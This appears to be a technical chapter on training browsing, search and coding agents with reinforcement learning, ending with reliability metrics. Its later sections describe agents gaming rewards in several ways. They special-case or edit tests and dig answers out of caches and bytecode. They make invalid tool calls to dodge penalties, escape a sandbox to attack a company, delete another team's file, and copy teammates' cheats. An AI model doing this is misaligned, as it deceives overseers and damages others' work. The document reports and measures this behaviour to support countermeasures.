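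For long tasks, the distinction between learning new abilities and using existing ones more reliably matters less in practice. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the chance of completing the task becomes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. RL has then made the whole task achievable, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Training has to reward shorter tasks or partial progress first, because an agent that never finishes has no successful attempts to learn from.

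## Training agents to search and browse

More than a year before AutoGPT, OpenAI trained a browsing model, WebGPT, to choose its searches and links and decide when it had read enough. Its training relied heavily on human demonstrations and judgements, and RL added little. Later teams replaced most of the human work with automatic checks of success, and RL then made a much larger difference.

### WebGPT

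At each step, the GPT-3 model that Nakano and colleagues trained could send a query to Bing, click a numbered link, find text in the page, scroll, or go back. It could also quote a passage, which the harness saved as a reference with the page's title and domain. The model could end browsing with a command to start writing its answer, or with another to skip the answer because the question was nonsensical or controversial. Browsing also ended when the model reached its maximum number of actions or the references reached their maximum total length. If there was at least one reference, the model then wrote its answer from the question and the references.

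The researchers combined four methods:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to copy the commands in the human demonstrations.
2. **A reward model.** People compared pairs of answers to the same question, and about 16,000 of these comparisons trained a second model to score answers.
3. **RL.** PPO trained the imitation model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
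4. **Best-of-n selection.** The model answered the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This requires no further training.

The scores r are scaled so that the difference between two answers gives the probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance.

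The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters, was trained by imitation, and used best-of-64 selection. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. They preferred the RL model to the imitation model 58% of the time, but preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone, so the researchers left RL out of their main models.

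Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 sampling outperformed RL. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model selects an answer after the browsing is finished. RL also made the attempts less varied, which left fewer distinct answers to select from, and it was more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model. However, best-of-64 requires 64 browsing sessions for every question, so RL was still useful when computation was limited. The researchers also found that tuning the imitation model carefully closed much of the gap they had first measured between it and RL, so a weak starting model can make later training look more effective than it is.

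### Phone screens and restaurant bookings

By 2024, language models could judge many tasks well enough to replace human scoring. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to operate Android phones from screenshots. One task was to go to newegg.com, search for "razer kraken" and select the first entry. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each attempt had succeeded, with an average error of 2.8% compared with human judges.

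Training began with about 500 recorded attempts by the starting model and continued with about 1,000 new attempts on emulated phones. Two value models selected the data the agent learned from. One estimated the chance of success for each instruction, so that training could favour successes on tasks the agent usually failed. The other estimated progress at each step and identified actions that brought the agent closer to its goal. The agent then learned to imitate those actions.

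Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on 96 web shopping tasks to 67.2%, from 17.7% for an agent trained only to imitate human demonstrations. On 96 general tasks, the rate rose from 14.6% to 71.9%. A simpler method that imitated the agent's own successful attempts reached 57.8% and 61.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the two value models. Failures to recover from a mistake fell more consistently than other kinds of failure. In one such failure, an agent trained only on demonstrations was asked what was on the menu at In-N-Out, accidentally opened voice input and stayed there until it ran out of steps.

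*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to collect training data. Its agent, based on Llama 3 70B, booked restaurant tables on the live OpenTable site in an average of 13.9 steps. On each page, the model proposed several actions and a copy of it ranked them. The search favoured actions that had high scores or few previous tries. At the end of each attempt, GPT-4V checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had completed the reservation.

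Each action's score combined its results with its ranking:

Q = α × (share of attempts with this action that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (score from the ranking)

If α is 0.5, for example, an action that succeeded in six of eight attempts and got 0.9 from the ranking has a score of (0.75 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.825. When two actions on the same page had sufficiently different scores, they became a training pair with a better action a⁺ and a worse one a⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs by minimising

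−log σ( β log[π(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h)] − β log[π(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h)] )

Here h is the agent's history, π_ref is the policy before the update, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in WebGPT's preference formula. The loss falls when the better action gains probability relative to the worse one. DPO can use recorded attempts, so the agent doesn't have to act on the live site during the update.

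| Version | Bookings completed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with a prompt | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 62.6% |
| Llama after imitating 600 of its successful attempts | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts added | 71.8% |
| DPO on individual actions from the tree search | 81.7% |
| The same agent, with tree search while booking | 95.4% |

Imitating successful attempts accounted for about three quarters of the gain from 18.6% to 81.7%. Training on the pairs of actions clearly helped further on this site, but not on WebShop, a simulated shop where tasks are about half as long. On WebShop, tree search alone raised an untrained agent from 28.6% to 48.4%, and the full method with search reached only 50.5%. As with WebGPT, much of the benefit came from trying several routes at the time of use.

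### Two training runs on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that people have checked, on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, judged its roughly 1,000 demonstrated instructions far too few to train a strong agent, so they had their system create more. After each round of training:

1. A language model writes new tasks based on ones the agent has just failed.
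2. A value model estimates the agent's chance of success on each new task. The harness keeps tasks with a score between 0.05 and 0.75, which are neither hopeless nor too easy.
3. The researchers remove tasks that are clearly unreasonable or impossible.
4. The agent attempts the remaining tasks, and a trained judge answers "YES" or "NO" from the instruction, the actions and the final page.
5. RL updates the agent, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous round's policy. Earlier successes of moderate difficulty stay in the training data so that the agent doesn't forget them.

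The judge agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 sampled attempts, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4-Turbo. Although about one in five of its verdicts was wrong, training still doubled the success rate reached by imitation. RL also changed how the agent dealt with failure. When a search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" returned nothing useful, the trained agent shortened it to "Pharmacy near CMU" instead of repeating it. Models trained only by imitation often got stuck in loops, such as scrolling down repeatedly.

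*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) dropped most of these components, including the generated tasks and the trained judge. It used only 647 existing tasks and WebArena's own programs for checking success. The agent received a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and a version of GRPO updated it from fresh attempts. To save memory, the harness replaced the HTML of earlier pages with a short placeholder but kept the full list of actions.

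| Method and model | Prompt only | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| WebRL, GLM-4 9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| WebRL, Llama 3.1 70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |
| WebAgent-R1, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| WebAgent-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The later conference version of *WebRL* reports a 47.3% success rate for the 70B model, which is three fewer tasks solved than in the earlier version. With the 8B model, WebAgent-R1 solves only four more tasks than WebRL. WebAgent-R1, the simpler method, therefore did about as well, but it needs a program that can check every training task, which most websites don't have.

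The small model needed imitation before RL. When Wei and colleagues skipped it, the 3B model's success rate fell slightly below its initial 6.1% during RL. The model often left out required arguments and so rarely earned a reward. Demonstrations with long written reasoning gave the model a better start, at 24.5%, but RL then raised its success rate only to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the fixed style of reasoning made the model less likely to try other approaches.

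Both 8B agents scored higher than OpenAI's o3, which completed 39.4% of the tasks with only a prompt. But such comparisons depend heavily on the prompt. Asking o4-mini to write out its thinking raised its score from 15.9% to 36.9% and about doubled the number of steps it took. The 8B agents had also trained on copies of the same five sites. *WEBSERV* (2025) criticizes WebAgent-R1 for running parallel attempts on a shared web server, where they could interfere with one another. For instance, one attempt might change a product's price while another is reading it, which could make the second fail even if the agent made no mistake.

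### Search-R1: search again or answer

Answering questions needs fewer kinds of action than operating a website, so it is easier to study how a model learns when to stop. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to make one choice repeatedly in the middle of their reasoning, which was whether to search again or answer. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The prompt asks the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search if it lacks some knowledge, and otherwise to answer.
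2. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer, each between its own pair of markers.
3. If it has written a query, the harness retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model continues reasoning from there.
4. If it has written an answer, the attempt ends. If it has written neither, the harness adds a note that the action was incorrect and lets the model try again. The limit is four actions.
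5. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

The queries and reasoning receive no direct reward, so PPO has to train the decision to search or stop from the final reward alone. Loss masking, which keeps the retrieved passages out of the update, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%.

One question was in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by RL without search wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb before answering, although it already had the city and state.

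The latest version of the paper reports these averages over seven sets of questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without searching | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| RL without search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| One search, using the question as the query | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% |

Each of the two RL methods was trained from two starting models, and these are the better results. The other 7B version of Search-R1 scored 38.5%, so the choice of starting model accounts for part of the lead. A 14B version reached 47.9%, compared with 35.7% for the best alternative.

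For roughly the first 100 training updates, the 7B model's responses got shorter as it dropped unnecessary words. They then grew longer as it searched more often, and the reward rose too. This suggests that searching more helped overall, though not necessarily that every search was useful. The reward did not penalize searching, so the extra query about McComb did not lower it.

More text per search did not always help. The 7B model averaged 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues think one passage often misses the needed fact, while five include more irrelevant text, and this irrelevant text can teach the model to ignore its search results.

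*ReSearch* (2025) presented much the same idea the same month. It used GRPO and likewise gave the model no examples of reasoning to copy. Developers could therefore train a basic search agent without human demonstrations, as long as they had questions with short, known answers.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI released its computer-using agent in January 2025 as part of a product called Operator. The agent works from screenshots and controls a virtual mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's safety report, supervised training taught the model to read screens and click accurately, while RL taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. WebRL and WebAgent-R1 also used supervised training before RL.

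Deep research followed in February, using a version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's safety report describes training the model on purpose-built browsing tasks. Some had known answers, while more open-ended ones had rubrics listing the criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded the attempts against these answers or rubrics. Grading with rubrics extends Search-R1's kind of reward to reports that have no single right answer.

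OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the RL algorithm or a comparison of the same model before and after browsing training. Outsiders can only infer how much of the products' performance came from RL and how much from a stronger starting model. The results with small open models make it plausible that RL contributed a lot, but they can't establish how much it contributed in a much larger model.

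Two Chinese companies disclosed more. Moonshot reported in June 2025 that RL had raised Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.6% to 26.9%. The training reward favoured shorter correct attempts over longer ones, which discourages long searches like the one for McComb. In September 2025, Alibaba released the weights of Tongyi DeepResearch, a model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Alibaba said it trained the model in three stages: further pretraining on generated agent data, imitation, and RL.

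OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Companies also train their general models to browse, as OpenAI did with o3 and o4-mini, so outsiders often have no version trained without browsing to compare them with.

The open work of 2026 shows the methods more clearly. *WebGym* (January 2026) used a simple form of RL that keeps only the successful attempts and makes their actions more likely. This raised the score of a visual agent based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL from 26.2% to 42.9% on WebGym's own test tasks. *OpenWebRL* (June 2026) starts with a small set of demonstrations by a stronger open model, then trains a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO in browsers on the live web. *Glasseek* (October 2026) offers an open recipe for training and testing search agents. It cites QUEST, which trains research agents entirely on synthetic tasks.

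### From practice sites to the live web

Copies of websites and local search indexes are convenient for training, but the skills agents learn on them may not carry over to live sites if too much changes between training and use.

Training an agent to use a search tool also improves its answers to new sets of questions when the tool stays the same. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on two of their seven question sets, where the 7B model averaged 45.7%, against 32.4% for a single search, a gain of about 13 points. The gain was almost the same on the other five sets, where the model averaged 42.1% against 29.6%. All seven tests used the same copy of Wikipedia, so they don't show how the model would do with a commercial search engine, where results change and some pages are slow, misleading or full of advertising.

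BrowseComp is a set of harder questions that require persistent browsing to find and connect obscure facts. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, including some chosen to mislead. *CAFE* (2026) trained 7B search agents on shorter, easier tasks and then tested them on BrowseComp-Plus. The training transferred, but accuracy stayed low. The untrained model answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, imitation and GRPO raised this to 6.8%, and CAFE's own method reached 7.7%.

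*DAGent* (2026) trains a model on BrowseComp-Plus and then tests it on two other benchmarks without further training, which the paper describes as standard practice. Each benchmark has its own fixed search system, so this is a stricter test than new questions on the same index, but it still doesn't test how the model handles the changes and faults of the live web.

An agent can fail completely on a new interface. Putta and colleagues first tested xLAM, a model trained partly on demonstrations from the simulated shop WebShop, on OpenTable. It completed 28.6% of the WebShop tasks but none of the OpenTable bookings, mainly because it didn't follow the instructions for navigating a live site. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, completed 18.6% of the bookings. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to WebShop training alone, but a good WebShop score clearly did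 not predict success on OpenTable.

Even an agent trained on live sites can become outdated. Bai and colleagues trained a phone agent on data from June 1 to 3, 2024, and tracked its performance from June 7 to 11. The agent's weights were frozen, and its success rate gradually fell as websites and apps changed. A copy that kept training on new attempts maintained its performance. A developer who trains an agent once therefore needs to test it regularly on the sites it uses, and may have to retrain it.

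Live training also means letting a partly trained agent act on real sites. Nakano and colleagues allowed WebGPT only to send queries and follow existing links. They warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference for its own answer, and that RL would probably reinforce this behavior if the model tried it.

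## Training agents to write and repair software

Software gives an agent a safer place to practise than the live web. A developer can copy a project into a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, and delete the container to undo anything the agent does there. The agent needs few tools, since it can do most tasks through a shell. Most projects also include tests, short programs that run part of the code and check its result, so a computer can score an attempt in minutes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train Composer, the model in the code editor Cursor, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a coding environment is much easier to simulate accurately than a robot's surroundings. They find the user harder to simulate than the computer.

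### One bug, from report to reward

Suppose someone reports that a program reads "1.5 GB" as 1 billion bytes instead of 1.5 billion. The agent receives this report, called an issue, and a copy of the project. An attempt might go as follows:

1. The agent searches the project for `parse_size`, the function that the issue mentions, and finds it in `units.py`.
2. It opens the file and reads the line `return int(float(number)) * FACTORS[unit]`, which drops the fraction before multiplying.
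3. It writes a short script that calls `parse_size("1.5 GB")`. The script prints 1000000000, which confirms the bug.
4. It changes the line to `return int(float(number) * FACTORS[unit])` and runs the script again. The output is now 1500000000.
5. It runs the project's existing tests, finds no failures and submits its work.

The harness then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, such as one for "1.5 GB", fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group, such as one for "2 MB", already pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

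### Commands designed for the model

In 2024 the choice of commands greatly affected how well an untrained agent wrote and repaired software. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands written for a language model. The file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. One command replaced a range of lines, and the harness rejected the edit if it introduced a syntax error. A search returned at most 50 results, and if there were more, the harness prompted the model to narrow its query.

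They tested versions of this interface on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, the set of real GitHub problems:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
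| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |

Showing search results one at a time, as many code editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands, because the agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget. The syntax check helped because errors led to more errors. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2%. A three-point difference is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects in the table could be due to chance.

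These results describe models that had little or no training in this kind of work. Later harnesses have often been simpler. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, while the older Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Training also lets developers adapt the model to the commands instead of designing commands to suit the model.

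### Making tasks from repositories

A training run needs thousands of bugs with tests. SWE-Gym, an early collection, took 2,438 real issues from GitHub and packaged each with its Python project and unit tests. Real issues are slow to prepare because every old version of a project needs its own compatible libraries, and many fixes came without a test.

SWE-smith, from 2025, starts with a project that runs and passes its tests, then introduces bugs, for example by having a language model rewrite a function or by automatically removing a condition. If a change makes at least one test fail, it becomes a task, and a language model writes an issue describing the bug. One working installation can therefore supply hundreds of tasks. The method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

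Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a larger version of the same idea, called feature deletion. An agent removes a feature from a project so that the rest still works but the feature's tests fail. The training task is to write the feature again. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing problems.

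A usable task must meet several conditions. The tests must give the same result each time they run on the same code, or the agent earns rewards at random. The issue must contain enough information for a competent programmer to pass the tests. If a hidden test for the size bug also checks that "1.5 gb" in lower case works, a correct fix for the reported problem gets a reward of 0. The answer must not be anywhere in the container. The model must succeed at the task sometimes but not always, because a group of identical rewards gives GRPO no training signal.

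*DeepSWE* (Together AI, 2025) shows how much the last condition matters. Together AI trained the model on 4,500 tasks from a third collection, R2E-Gym, after removing projects that also appear in the test set. Training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith brought little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. A stronger starting model would have solved more of those tasks, so the collections themselves are not necessarily bad.

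### Comparing the patch or running the tests

Running tests requires a working container for each task. *SWE-RL* (2025) avoids this by comparing the model's patch (its proposed code changes) with the one the project's developers accepted. The model receives the issue and the relevant files and writes a patch in a single response. A badly formatted answer gets −1, and any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1.

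A common measure of similarity is

s = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of the two texts. For the size bug, counting only the changed line, three possible patches score as follows:

| The model's line | Similarity to the real fix | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| `return int(float(number) * FACTORS[unit])` | 1.00 | Pass |
| `return int(float(number) + FACTORS[unit])` | 0.98 | Fail |
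| `return round(float(number) * FACTORS[unit])` | 0.93 | Pass |

The second line scores higher than the third, even though it adds where it should multiply and the third works. But a graded score lets the model learn before it can fix a bug completely. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the model learned less about repair than it did with graded scores.

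Later work found limits to text similarity as a reward. *Satori-SWE* (2025) found that training on text similarity reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. Training with a learned reward model improved repairs but led to more syntax errors. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that text similarity was unreliable below 0.5. Scores from a language model that judged whether two patches did the same thing worked better, and still helped when the code looked quite different.

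DeepSWE instead rewards working code. Its agent has a shell, a search tool, a file editor and a command to submit, and it can take up to 100 steps. The reward is 1 if the patch passes a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran at once. In 200 updates, that makes

64 × 8 × 200 = 102,400 attempts

| | SWE-RL | DeepSWE |
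|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
| The model's job | Write one patch from the issue and files | Search, edit, run and submit over many turns |
| Reward | Similarity to the accepted patch | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| Needs a container for each training task | No | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.0%, choosing from 500 patches per issue | 42.2% with one attempt, 59% choosing from 16 |

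On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, DeepSWE solved 42.2% of the tasks and SWE-RL solved 41.0%. This gap understates DeepSWE's lead, because SWE-RL's score depends on choosing among hundreds of patches. The starting models also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the reward. The effect of RL is clearer from DeepSWE's own starting model, Qwen3, which solved 23% of the tasks before RL and 42% after six days of training on 64 H100 processors.

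The researchers applied RL to Qwen3 without the initial imitation training that most of the web agents in the previous section needed. Qwen3 could already solve nearly a quarter of the tasks, so it had successes to reinforce from the start. The researchers also tried RL on four models first trained to copy Claude's attempts, but none improved after 100 iterations.

Together AI excluded attempts from the training update if they ran out of time, steps or context, even when the code passed the tests. An agent might fix the bug in ten steps and then alter unrelated files until it reached the limit, and a reward would reinforce those edits as well as the fix. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, excluding these attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

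### Coding models in 2026

The largest training runs now start from open-weight models that have already had a lot of RL. An early example is Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which Zhang and colleagues say was trained in 20,000 environments at once. The makers of coding tools then train these models further in their own harnesses.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) gives the most detail. Composer 2 starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large body of code, then used RL in copies of real Cursor sessions. Each copy runs in its own virtual machine, and one cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The final reward also applies to the summaries the model writes during compaction, so training favours those that keep what the agent needs later.

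Passing tests is only part of the reward. Cursor also scores coding style and communication, and penalises bad habits such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. Another penalty discourages unnecessary effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, an extra unit of effort adds 1 to the penalty at the start but only 0.1 after 99 units. The penalty therefore discourages wasted steps on easy tasks but lets the agent keep working on hard ones without losing much more reward.

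Cognition trained its models SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 from later versions of Kimi. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) give scores for the starting models as well:

| Trained model | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
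| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Composer 2's gains come from both pretraining and RL. In a smaller experiment, Cursor found that models with more pretraining on code also earned higher rewards in RL, so the two contributions can't be separated by subtraction. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already received extensive RL for coding. This training still added five or six points on many tests, a smaller gain than SWE-1.7's on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 remains far behind GPT-6 Astra, at 57.9%.

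CursorBench belongs to Cursor and FrontierCode to Cognition, and each company's model does better on its own test. On FrontierCode, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 25.6%, below even the untrained Kimi K2.7 Code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis rated Composer 2.5 more favorably, ranking it third on its index of coding agents.

Cursor's report also includes evidence on whether RL teaches new abilities. During Composer 2's training, the best score from several attempts rose along with the average. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL did more than make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The original model might still match the trained one if given enough attempts.

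### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

A reward of 1 for passing tests is also a reward for anything else that makes them pass. For the size bug, an agent could add

`if text == "1.5 GB": return 1500000000`

which passes the test and leaves "2.5 GB" wrong. This is special-casing. An agent can also edit the test or the program that runs it, or find the answer and copy it. The published fix may be on the web, in the project's version history or in the model's own training data.

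Suppose a model properly fixes a hard bug in 2% of attempts, special-cases the test in 6% and fails in the other 92%. The test harness rewards the first two outcomes equally. If RL eliminates the failures and raises both kinds of success in proportion, the measured success rate rises from 8% to 100%, but the model properly fixes the bug in only 25% of attempts and special-cases the test in the other 75%. Penalizing extra steps makes special-casing even more common if it takes fewer steps than a proper fix.

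Composer 2.5 found answers in less obvious places. In one feature-deletion task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor detected both cases with monitoring agents. When developers generate thousands of tasks automatically, they can accidentally leave an answer in any of them.

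Models also exploit rewards based on real users' responses. Jackson and colleagues update Composer from these responses as often as every five hours. At first they discarded attempts containing an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

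Cheating can affect more than a training score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped an offline sandbox during a cybersecurity test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### How often agents cheat

An ordinary coding test can't easily distinguish cheating from an unusual but legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the instructions. If the instructions require a function to return 4 and the test requires 5, no program that follows the instructions can pass, so any agent that passes has cheated. An agent that reports the contradiction instead scores zero, which is the desired result. The leading models of 2025 cheated often, and stronger models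 generally cheated more.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined successful attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the models were not warned against it, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts solved the task without cheating.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares newer models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It also counts cheating that doesn't involve tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

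| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates are uncertain enough that the order at the top could easily change (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The strongest models now have some of the lowest rates, unlike in ImpossibleBench a year earlier. The two tests use different tasks, but the tracker shows that a very capable agent doesn't have to cheat often. It doesn't show which part of a company's training caused the difference.

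### Countermeasures

The easiest precautions change the environment. The harness can restore the original test files before scoring, which makes editing them useless, and can include tests that the agent never sees. A hidden test of "2.5 GB" would catch the special case above. Developers can also delete later commits and caches from the container and restrict its internet access, as Cursor does by routing all traffic through a filter. Each of these precautions blocks a known exploit, but the two that Composer 2.5 found suggest that a capable model will find others.

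Developers can find these other routes by monitoring trajectories, and then have to change the reward. Jackson and colleagues began counting broken tool calls as failures. When monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, they also adjusted the reward for edits, and the editing rate stabilised.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's tests, a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Stricter prompts sometimes increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

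When agents share their work, a harness that catches a cheat should also delete it from the shared record, because a rejection notice leaves the method there for the next agent to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any examples from teammates. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

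## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Even an agent that never cheats can fail at a task it completed an hour ago. A single success rate doesn't measure this inconsistency, because an agent that always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 can get the same score as one with a 60% chance of completing each task. The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the failures do.

### How errors add up

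If a task takes n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the whole task with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would have to get 99.5% of steps right.

Real agents depart from this formula because they can repair some of their errors. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step ends well becomes

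p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 and recovers from an error with probability r = 0.8, its effective success rate per step is 0.99, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. This is why rerunning a script after changing the code helps an agent so much.

Errors also make further errors more likely, as SWE-agent's failed edits did, and an agent can't recover from some errors. If one of the 20 steps is a payment that the agent sends to the wrong account 10% of the time, it can complete at most 90% of tasks, however well it does everything else. Evaluators therefore can't calculate an agent's reliability from its average success per step, and have to run whole tasks several times each to measure it.

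### At least once, or every time

Pass@k counts the tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts. A second measure, pass^k, is the share that it completes in all k. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, they are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but as k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a good set of tests can for code. Pass^k suits a customer-service agent, since each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

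Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, report both for 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant, which they based on more than 10 million real requests. The agent works among a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The November release covered 12 models in five harnesses, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 combinations and

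59 × 3 × 3 × 100 = 53,100 runs

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, those last two rates would have been 94.7% (1 − 0.375³) and 24.4% (0.625³). The three published rates imply that it completed about 11.5% of tasks exactly once and 14.8% exactly twice.

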